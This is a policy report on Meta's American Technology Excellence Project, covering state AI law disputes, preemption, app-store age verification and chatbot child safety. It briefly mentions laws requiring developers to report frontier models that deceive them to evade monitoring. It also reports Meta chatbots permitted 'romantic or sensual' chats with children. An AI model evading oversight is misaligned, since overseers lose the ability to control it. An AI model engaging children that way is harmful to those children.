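# The American Technology Excellence Project: Meta's September 2025 launch and its stated aims

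## What Meta announced in September 2025

On September 23, 2025, Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), a political group to help elect state lawmakers, from either party, whom Meta regards as friendly to the technology industry and artificial intelligence. Meta promised the group "tens of millions" of dollars and gave it three aims, which it called pillars: defending US technology leadership, advancing AI progress, and putting parents in charge of how children use apps and AI. ATEP was the second such group Meta had set up in two months.

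### Background

The launch came less than three months after the Senate rejected a limit on state AI laws that Meta had wanted. Earlier in 2025, the House of Representatives had passed a version of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium would have been a sweeping case of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft.

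Opposition had come from both parties. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsored the amendment with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. According to Cantwell, the Senate's draft would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal broadband money. This is the winning side's account, but the 99-1 vote leaves little doubt that opposition was broad.

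States therefore kept their power to legislate. By the time ATEP launched, 38 of them had adopted AI laws in 2025, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that Quartz cited.

Meta began in its home state in August 2025, when it announced a group called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "Meta". The Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*, drawing on reporting by Politico, put the initial investment at tens of millions of dollars and named two Meta vice presidents for public policy, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, as the principal officers.

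In the same month, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a larger and broader effort called Leading the Future, a network of political committees with $100 million behind it. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) listed the AI search company Perplexity among the other early backers. The network's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent $10 million against a single Senate candidate in California's 2024 primary, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the moratorium.

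The leaders of Leading the Future complained that opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation" and promised to fight policies that would help China overtake the United States in AI. Meta made almost the same case a month later, but Quiroz-Gutierrez did not name it among Leading the Future's backers, and it put its money into its own groups.

### The launch

Meta gave the news of ATEP exclusively to Axios, which published it on September 23, and supplied statements to other outlets. In Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland said that, of some 1,100 state technology bills introduced that year, the company wanted to fend off those it considered poorly drafted because they could hurt the country in its AI race with China.

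Rice, the policy vice president and an officer of the California group, gave the formal statement. He complained of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", meaning state technology laws that differ from one another. He argued that state lawmakers were in a unique position to keep America ahead in technology.

Meta chose Brian Baker, a longtime Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to run the group. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to a New York Times report cited by Quartz. In his statement for the launch, Baker called for state legislators "who will champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries".

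Meta told CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, that ATEP would back candidates regardless of party. This mostly explains the hiring of consultants from both parties. Republicans control some state legislatures and Democrats control others, so a company that wants allies in every majority has to work with both. Political consultants usually work for one party and know its candidates and primary voters. The moratorium vote had also just shown that a Republican majority did not guarantee support for the industry's position. In August, Leading the Future had also chosen leaders from both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of its two heads, had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and the other, Zac Moffatt, had worked for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign.

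Outside observers mostly took the launch as a sign that AI policy was now being made in the states. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that Meta had lobbied for years in Washington but that influence over AI policy now lay in the statehouses. Axios added that technology lobbyists had done well in Washington because Congress passes so few bills, whereas state legislatures pass them much more easily. A company that relies on bills failing on their own is in a weaker position in the states and has more reason to care who the legislators are.

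Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, was less sure that the existing bills explained the effort. He found the strength of the industry's resistance "a bit surprising", since the proposed rules were not strict, and suggested that the companies were preparing for much larger demands later. On his account, ATEP was aimed more at future legislatures than at the bills of 2025, though Meta's own statements are consistent with either explanation.

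### Legal form and disclosure

Axios called ATEP both a super PAC and a "nonfederal PAC". A political action committee, or PAC, is a group that raises and spends money to influence elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if it works independently of their campaigns and gives them no money directly. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, gives the official name as "independent expenditure-only political committee" in its *Campaign Terminology*.

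Super PACs date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Later that year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down limits on donations to groups that spend only independently of candidates, according to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*.

Strictly speaking, a super PAC spends on races for Congress or the presidency and must report its donors to the FEC, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. "Nonfederal" means that ATEP focuses on state and local elections. State campaign finance laws, which vary, therefore govern what it may do and what it must report. Anyone tracing ATEP's money has to check several sources rather than the single federal database that covers federal super PACs.

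For tax purposes, ATEP is a Section 527 organization, named after the section of the tax code that exempts groups whose main purpose is to influence elections. *Tax information for political organizations*, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, includes parties, candidates' committees and PACs in this category. A group can be both a super PAC and a 527, because "super PAC" refers to how it may raise and spend money and "527" refers to how the government taxes it.

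A new 527 group generally must file a notice, Form 8871, with the IRS within 24 hours of forming. According to the IRS, the notice lists the group's purpose, officers, directors, highly paid employees and related entities. The group must then report the money it receives and spends periodically on Form 8872. It must name everyone who gave it $200 or more in the calendar year and everyone it paid $500 or more, with amounts, dates and the purpose of each payment. The IRS publishes these reports online. A group that omits required information faces a penalty of 21 percent of the sums concerned.

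These rules limit what the public learns, and when. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 8872* (2020) let a group report only twice in an odd-numbered year, with the report for July to December due on January 31. A group launched in September 2025 could wait four months before itemizing anything. The IRS also tells groups to leave out independent expenditures, which are spending on messages that openly urge voters to elect or defeat a particular candidate, made without consulting any candidate. Super PACs mainly do this kind of spending, so Form 8872 may show that Meta gave money but not which candidates the money helped. A group that works only on state and local offices need not file the form if it already makes similar reports to a state and the state publishes them.

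Meta announced its part in ATEP itself, so none of this hides it. The rules matter more for tracing where the money went, and state filings are often the better record of that.

According to Meta's political engagement page, the Head of Global Policy oversees all corporate political activity with help from the policy, communications and legal departments. A committee of independent directors on Meta's board oversees the company's policy on political contributions, but Meta does not claim on the page that they approve each payment or candidate. Meta also states there that it makes no campaign contribution expecting something in return.

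### The wording of the three aims

Meta described ATEP's aims several times in slightly different words. Holland gave the fullest version, as reported by Axios, which listed three aims: promoting and defending US technology companies and leadership, advocating for AI progress, and "putting parents in charge of ...".

The list Meta gave CIO Dive matches Holland's almost word for word on the first two points. The third is shortened to "Putting parents in charge", with no mention of what they would be in charge of.

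ATEP also had to state its purpose to the IRS, and in that statement the third aim concerns children's "online activities", with no mention of AI. The difference may only be one of phrasing, since a child who talks to a chatbot is online. But the promise to give parents control over AI in particular comes from a spokesperson's comment to a reporter, not the group's formal statement of purpose. All three versions leave open whether parents would gain control through a law on app stores, which Meta was already advocating, or by some other means.

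Holland named the third aim to Axios, but Rice and Baker did not mention it in the launch statements that the press quoted. Rice described the candidates Meta wanted to support as people who welcome AI development, stand up for the country's technology industry and "defend American tech leadership". There is no reference to parents or children in that description, or in Baker's remarks in CIO Dive and Quartz, which were about innovation and foreign adversaries. Launch-day statements are short and leave things out, so this is weak evidence about what Meta intended, but it does suggest that the company expected the first two aims to be its main argument for the group.

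The first aim, with its phrase "U.S. technology companies and leadership", treats the interests of the companies and the standing of the country as a single cause. The two can differ, and much of the criticism of ATEP is about whether they do. Meta is plainer about its own interest on its political engagement page, where it writes that ATEP will support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities". The priorities listed there include privacy, competition and the legal protection of platforms, as well as AI and young people. By that description, a candidate might earn ATEP's support for reasons that none of the three aims covers.

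Meta later added two more groups to the page, the Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. ATEP was expected to channel its money through them. Their filings name Meta as a related organization but don't include the three aims in any form. *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*, the groups' entries in ProPublica's database of 527 filings, both list the group's purpose as to "support or oppose the election of state and local candidates", which could describe almost any state political committee.

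### What Meta left open

Holland told Axios that Meta could not yet share which states ATEP would focus on first and had not decided how many people the group would employ. Meta described the budget only as "tens of millions" of dollars, the same phrase it had used for its California group a month earlier. A more specific figure, a deposit of $45 million, became public later.

Leading the Future had been more specific in August. Its founders announced a total of $100 million in funding and named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states where it would work, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Neither Rice nor Baker named a bill that ATEP wanted to stop or a legislator it wanted to elect. Meta may have announced its group at an earlier stage of planning, more than a year before the November 2026 elections.

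## Technology leadership and AI progress: the dispute over state laws

Meta's first two aims, defending US technology leadership and advancing AI progress, rest on the same argument about state laws. In the statement published by Axios, Rice said that inconsistent regulations "threaten homegrown innovation and investments in AI", and Holland warned of harm in the race with China. The implied reasoning is that a company offering an AI system nationwide has to obey every state's laws. If those laws differ, the company would spend more on lawyers and paperwork and be less sure what it may release. Investors would become more cautious, products would arrive later, and Chinese companies, which do not face 50 state legislatures at home, would catch up.

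### The case against a patchwork

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made this case more fully on December 1, 2026, when it released a survey of the year's state AI bills. CCIA (2026) warned that companies face different definitions, obligations and enforcement standards from state to state, which can raise their costs and make new products harder to develop. Its state policy director, Megan Stokes, asked for narrow safeguards against harmful conduct and a consistent national approach.

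Small companies may suffer most, since they have few lawyers. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said that California's main AI safety law set a precedent for "50 compliance regimes" that startups lacked the resources to navigate, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) objected to the timing, arguing that legislators had had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating a technology that had only recently come into wide use.

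Laws in California and New York illustrate the differences. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, six days after ATEP's launch. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more have additional duties under both laws, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

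If one of these models deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report the incident to New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. In California, it has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes further differences. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the oversight office's expenses. It also gives the department broad power to write more rules, which California's law does not give its own agency, so the two states' requirements could diverge further.

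The deadlines differ, but a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both. The patchwork argument would be much stronger if one state required what another prohibited, but neither Meta's launch statements nor CCIA's announcement included an example of such a conflict.

### The figure of 1,100 bills

To illustrate the patchwork, Meta cited a figure that Axios reported as 1,100 technology policy proposals and CIO Dive reported as more than 1,100 "AI-related bills". Neither outlet named a source for the figure, but CIO Dive's description is almost certainly the right one. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, had counted 1,080 AI bills by August 2025, according to its *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, and 1,136 by November 21, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws*. Its count would have been around 1,100 in late September. The National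 Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted slightly fewer for the year, 1,033, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025).

The figure is a poor measure of regulation. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, including bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees. It also counts spending to attract AI investment and bills to create a "right to compute", which Meta would presumably welcome. Lawmakers in New York and several other states often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and both copies count toward the total.

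Most of the bills also failed. By the end of 2025, states had enacted 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced that year, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Only 28 of the new laws, or about 2 percent of all the bills introduced, placed specific duties on private companies that develop AI or use it in their business. Nearly half of the new laws dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

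Other trackers give different totals because they count different things. The main edition of Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. PYMNTS reported NCSL's rounded figures for 2025. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) shows a sharp rise in bills introduced in 2026, but Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that slightly fewer bills had become law by July 1 than a year earlier.

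| Count | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| MultiState, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL in PYMNTS, 2025 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025, private sector only | 210 | 20 |
| Brennen, January to June 2025 | not given | 121 |
| Brennen, January to June 2026 | not given | 109 |
| MultiState, 2026 up to March | 1,561 | not given |

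The 2026 figures are incomplete. California, for example, had not yet enacted an AI law by July and went on to enact several.

### The critics' replies

State legislators who favor regulation mostly agree that a national standard would be better, but they are acting because Congress has not. PYMNTS reported that Chelsea Canada of NCSL called congressional inaction a key driver of the state bills. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports a similar view from the act's two sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores would have preferred a federal law, but said "the optimal version is one that exists". He argued against waiting because companies under pressure to raise money or meet quarterly targets are tempted to skip safety checks, and he thought they had already fallen short of commitments they made to the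 White House in 2023. A legal minimum would reduce that temptation by binding their competitors too.

On this view, uniformity is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but it doesn't justify states doing nothing in the meantime. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

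Other critics deny that there is much of a patchwork. Five days before ATEP's launch, the Consumer Federation of America published a rebuttal of such claims, Winters and Weiland's *Debunking The Deregulators* (2025). Hayden's more detailed rebuttal for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, is *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), which exam, which examines 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33, from 12 states, placed duties on developers or on businesses using AI. Hayden saw growing agreement on matters such as safety and transparency that Congress could use as a template. Hayden also accepts that a narrowly written federal law could be useful, so the report is not a case against all preemption.

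The number of state laws, however, is a limited measure of their effect. A single California law can bind every leading developer, because none of them wants to give up the California market. Meta could also reply that bills fail partly because companies fight them, and that ATEP exists to continue the fight. The laws' requirements are a better measure. Hansen of CivAI found the 2025 proposals mild but expected stricter ones because of concerns about how chatbots talk to users and how AI helps hackers.

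Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, told CIO Dive that the technology industry increasingly regards any new AI regulation as too much. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took the launch as a sign that state laws were "becoming a real threat to AI companies", arguing that companies do not start super PACs over things that do not matter. The launch is good evidence that Meta takes the laws seriously, but not that they harm the country, which is what the first aim is about. Valente, the Forrester analyst, said there would clearly be no federal regulation. If so, states would be choosing between their own rules and none, which is how Bores and Gounardes saw it.

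### Meta's position on SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Meta has not openly fought every state AI law, but it did oppose SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Wiener introduced in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. Meta wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

Accounts of Meta's position on SB 53, the successor, conflict. GovTech listed Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, but cited only a letter from OpenAI. When Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that neither Meta nor OpenAI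 openly championed the bill, and that CCIA and other trade groups with some of the big AI developers as members urged Newsom to veto it. A California State Assembly analysis names trade groups, not Meta, in its summary of the opposition. Meta probably left the public opposition to others and accepted the law once its enactment was certain.

Anthropic, a rival AI developer, endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Its policy head, Jack Clark, also said that federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws. A company can therefore share Meta's worry about inconsistent laws and still support a state law.

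Meta's stance on the RAISE Act was more hostile, though the evidence is indirect. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, told New York lawmakers in June 2025 that the bill was "unworkable", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one. CCIA (2025) asked for a veto, arguing that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. In a letter organized by ParentsTogether and the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, more than 150 New York parents complained of aggressive lobbying against "even the most basic AI safety requirements".

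The final law is milder than the bill these companies fought. According to Transformer, the legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model if the developer's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The maximum fine is now $3 million, less than a tenth of the $45 million deposited in ATEP.

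Hochul's rewrite also brought the two largest state safety laws closer together. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* pointed out that repeating these duties in New York was largely redundant, since large developers already had most of them in California. Illinois legislators followed the same model in 2026 but added yearly audits by outside firms, starting in 2028. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

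ATEP is an odd remedy for inconsistent state laws, because state lawmakers cannot pass a national standard. They can copy one another's laws, but a legislator who votes against copying California's leaves the states as different as before. Electing friendly state lawmakers makes much more sense if Meta's main objection is that state laws are too strict or too numerous.

### Federal preemption since the launch

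After the Senate rejected the moratorium, the White House looked for other ways to limit state laws. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order created a task force to bring the challenges, according to Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy. It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, but it named child safety and data centers among the subjects states should remain free to regulate.

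Overriding a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, not just an executive order. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws. Hayden counted two failed attempts in Congress by then. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law.

The pressure may still have had an effect. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. States had almost stopped considering broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado had greatly narrowed the one it passed in 2024. But the states that held back did not differ clearly from the others in party control or in the broadband money they stood to lose, so it is hard to know how much the order contributed.

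### Have state laws slowed American AI?

Meta's argument depends on this question, and there is little direct evidence either way. CCIA's announcement gives no figure for compliance costs, and Meta gave none at ATEP's launch. SB 53 and the RAISE Act appear to cost large developers fairly little, since the duties they impose are mostly writing, publishing and reporting. The RAISE Act's duties don't apply to companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them.

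McCune's concern for startups therefore applies more to the narrower laws on particular uses of AI. MultiState counted 15 of these in its November 2025 review, on subjects including health care, algorithmic pricing and food delivery. A small company selling software to health insurers in many states might well have to adapt it several times.

American companies still make the strongest public models in late 2026, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. This shows that the United States can keep its lead while some states regulate AI. Nobody knows how large the lead would have been without the state laws, so they may still have done harm. Chips, money and skilled researchers also affect the lead, and comparing the two countries cannot separate their effects from those of the laws.

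It is also too early to judge the laws' effects. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Colorado delayed its law before narrowing it. The American lead is therefore a weak argument for the critics, but Meta's 2025 warning was also a forecast about laws that had barely begun to operate. That forecast is further weakened because the RAISE Act applies to developers that make their models available in New York, which would include a Chinese company doing business there.

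The most useful evidence would be companies' own records, which could show what developers spend on each state's requirements, beyond safety work they would have done anyway, and whether lawyers delayed any releases. Meta's case would be stronger if a company launched a model elsewhere weeks before launching it in California or New York and gave the law as its reason. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after the laws took effect, although there may be too few of them for a firm result. Comparing investment in strict and lenient states would reveal less, because the duties depend on where a developer offers its model, not where it has its offices.

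The claim about China depends on state laws being burdensome enough to delay the release of American models. A few million dollars in paperwork would hardly matter to a company of Meta's size, but a delay of several months for each new model could use up most of the American lead.

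## Putting parents in charge: what the third aim means

On its political engagement page, Meta asks for laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. This is the only concrete proposal on the page that matches the third aim. Apple and Google, which run the two main phone app stores, would have to do most of the new work.

### How an app-store law works

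The Texas App Store Accountability Act, passed in 2025 as Senate Bill 2420, is close to what Meta wants. According to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*, the law requires an app store to check each user's age by any "commercially reasonable" method and to link a minor's account to a parent's or guardian's. The store must then get that adult's permission before the minor downloads an app or buys something inside one.

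When the store asks a parent for consent, it has to give them the app's age rating and explain what personal data the app would collect, use or share, according to a federal appeals court order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (5th Cir. 2026).

The app store sends an app the user's age range if the developer asks for it. Apple and Google built tools for this before the law's planned start in January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*.

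Developers such as Meta must rate their own apps and describe the content that led to each rating. They must also notify the store of significant changes, including new ways to charge users and material changes in how the app works. A developer that applies common industry standards consistently and in good faith is not liable if a rating is wrong. The law does not limit how Meta runs Instagram's feed or chatbot for a child once a parent has approved the app.

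### Meta's case for a single checkpoint

A teenager may use dozens of apps, each with its own settings and way of guessing ages. Under Meta's proposal, a parent would approve them all in one place. The app store would check the child's age once, so a child could not get around the rules by giving each new app a false birthday. Fewer companies would need to see proof of age, and the rule would also cover small apps that have no parental controls.

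When Meta (2026) announced a legal settlement with state attorneys general in August, it also argued that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another", so rules for a single company protect children less than they seem to. The idea also has supporters outside the industry. *Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026), from the conservative group American Principles Project, called the court's decision a victory for parents who had long wanted more control.

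Meta also promises more consistent protection, complaining that the current patchwork of child-safety laws is cumbersome for parents. Consistency would require states to pass similar app-store laws, and they have not done so. California's Assembly Bill 1043, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, relies on the age entered when someone sets up a device, and nobody has to verify it. Apps receive an age range, as Meta wants, but the law does not require the parental approval for downloads that Meta also wants. As signed, the law applies from January 2027.

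Utah enacted the first app-store law in March 2025, and its main requirements were due to take effect in May 2026. *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law* reports that Louisiana also passed a version and that Congress was considering one by the end of 2025.

### Objections over privacy and free speech

An app store has to check adults too to find out who is a child. Apple objected in 2025 that the Texas law would make it collect sensitive information from people who only wanted a weather app. Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Keeps Texas App Store Law Alive* raised similar concerns about privacy, and about the state placing a checkpoint between Texans and digital markets.

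The Texas law partly addresses this objection by limiting stores to the minimum data needed for the law's purposes and requiring them to encrypt what they transmit. But that minimum could still include an identity document, depending on the method a store chooses.

The app stores do not object to age signals in themselves. A Google official called California's AB 1043 a "thoughtful approach", according to PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules*. PYMNTS also reported that the late opposition came from Hollywood studios, which objected because families often share one streaming account with separate profiles for parents and children.

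A student group and CCIA, the technology trade association, filed separate lawsuits on free-speech grounds before the Texas law took effect. CCIA was trying to block the kind of law that Meta, one of its members, asks for. Apple and Google are also members, and Meta notes on its page that it does not always agree with groups it belongs to.

In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law. He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and to get a parent's consent before a minor could enter and again before the minor could buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which a state must use the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal.

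The Fifth Circuit suspended Pitman's order in May 2026 and gave its reasons on June 4. The judges considered a download a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange and accept a contract. Some of those contracts make children give up the right to sue. The judges therefore thought Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between the rule and its goal of protecting children. They also thought Pitman had gone too far by blocking enforcement against everyone, not just the companies and people who had sued.

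This reasoning is more convincing for apps that sell things or collect data than for a library or news app that does neither, where the bookstore comparison is strongest. Law professor Eric Goldman, who opposes all online age-verification mandates, also criticized the court in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* for first letting the law take effect without explaining why.

ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to block the law on July 6. Texas could enforce it while the appeal continued, but neither court had made a final ruling on whether it was constitutional. Many companies had to restart work they had put aside after Pitman's order, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

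### What happens after the download

Critics of the proposal, including Google in 2025, have accused Meta of trying to shift its own duties onto app stores. Parents would also have to read the ratings and answer each request. A tired parent may approve everything, and a child can still reach many services through a web browser.

The more serious complaint is that parents who can approve or refuse an app still can't change its design. State attorneys general suing Meta alleged that it had built features into Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General.

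Age checks make duties toward children easier to enforce, because the maker of an app that receives a reliable age signal can no longer claim that it did not know a user was 12. Meta makes a similar argument, that platforms could give more teenagers the protections meant for them if ages were verified. But age checks help only if the app's maker has such duties or takes them on voluntarily.

The trial in the states' case against Meta began on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to limit teen social media use and pay about $18 billion over ten years, although 30 percent of that money depends on YouTube and TikTok making matching payments and adopting similar limits. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) stressed that the limits would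 be legally binding rather than company policy. They still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced them.

Some of the terms give parents more control. For example, teenagers would have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram that they could turn off only with a parent's permission. Other terms apply regardless of what parents do. Meta must look harder for accounts belonging to children under 13, block extreme makeup filters for teenagers and let an independent auditor test its compliance each year for five years.

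New Mexico did not join the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, whose office had won the first jury verdict against Meta over child safety, said it fell short of what his state had already secured (Gioino, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, credited years of outside pressure for the agreement in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta settled with the trial already under way, which supports that view.

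In the same announcement, Meta promised to keep campaigning for app-store laws. It evidently considers these laws compatible with duties on its own apps, at least when accepting those duties avoids a trial.

### Chatbots and children

The third aim also promises parents control over AI. Meta made that promise at ATEP's launch, a month after Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

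Parents could not have fixed this at the app store, because they did not know about the rules and only Meta could change them. The chatbot was also available inside apps that many families had approved years earlier. The Texas law might now require Meta to notify the store when it adds such a feature, since the addition could count as a material change.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation within a day of the report. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry into the risks that companion chatbots pose to children. It demanded information from several companies, including Meta, without accusing them of breaking the law. That month, Meta and OpenAI announced changes to how their chatbots respond to teenagers who ask about suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The $18 billion settlement came from a separate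 case about social media, and Meta's summary of the terms does not mention chatbots.

In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it worked on a new version. Meta then added more tools for parents:

- In July 2026, it said it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).
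- In October 2026, it brought parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, explains. The tools are available worldwide and also let parents restrict use of the app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

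These tools go further than an app-store check because they work after the download, but Meta still decides what its chatbots may say to a child and when to alert a parent.

California has put some of those decisions into law. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot operators to try to prevent conversations that encourage suicide or self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. Chatbots must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) named Meta among the companies covered. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill alongside a law that prevents AI developers from escaping liability by arguing that the technology acted autonomously, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

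Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversations. He feared that the bill could become a ban on all chatbot use by minors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that it would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

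In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* cites another advocacy group's count that technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months opposing this and related measures. That figure is an industry total, so it does not show how much Meta spent or which bills the company opposed.

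Meta's own stance on chatbot bills is harder to establish than its stance on app stores. On its political engagement page, it calls for "smart regulation" of AI but does not name any duty it would accept for chatbot makers. The dispute has continued in other states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their main products from new rules, but it focused on Google.

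### In addition to company duties, or instead of them?

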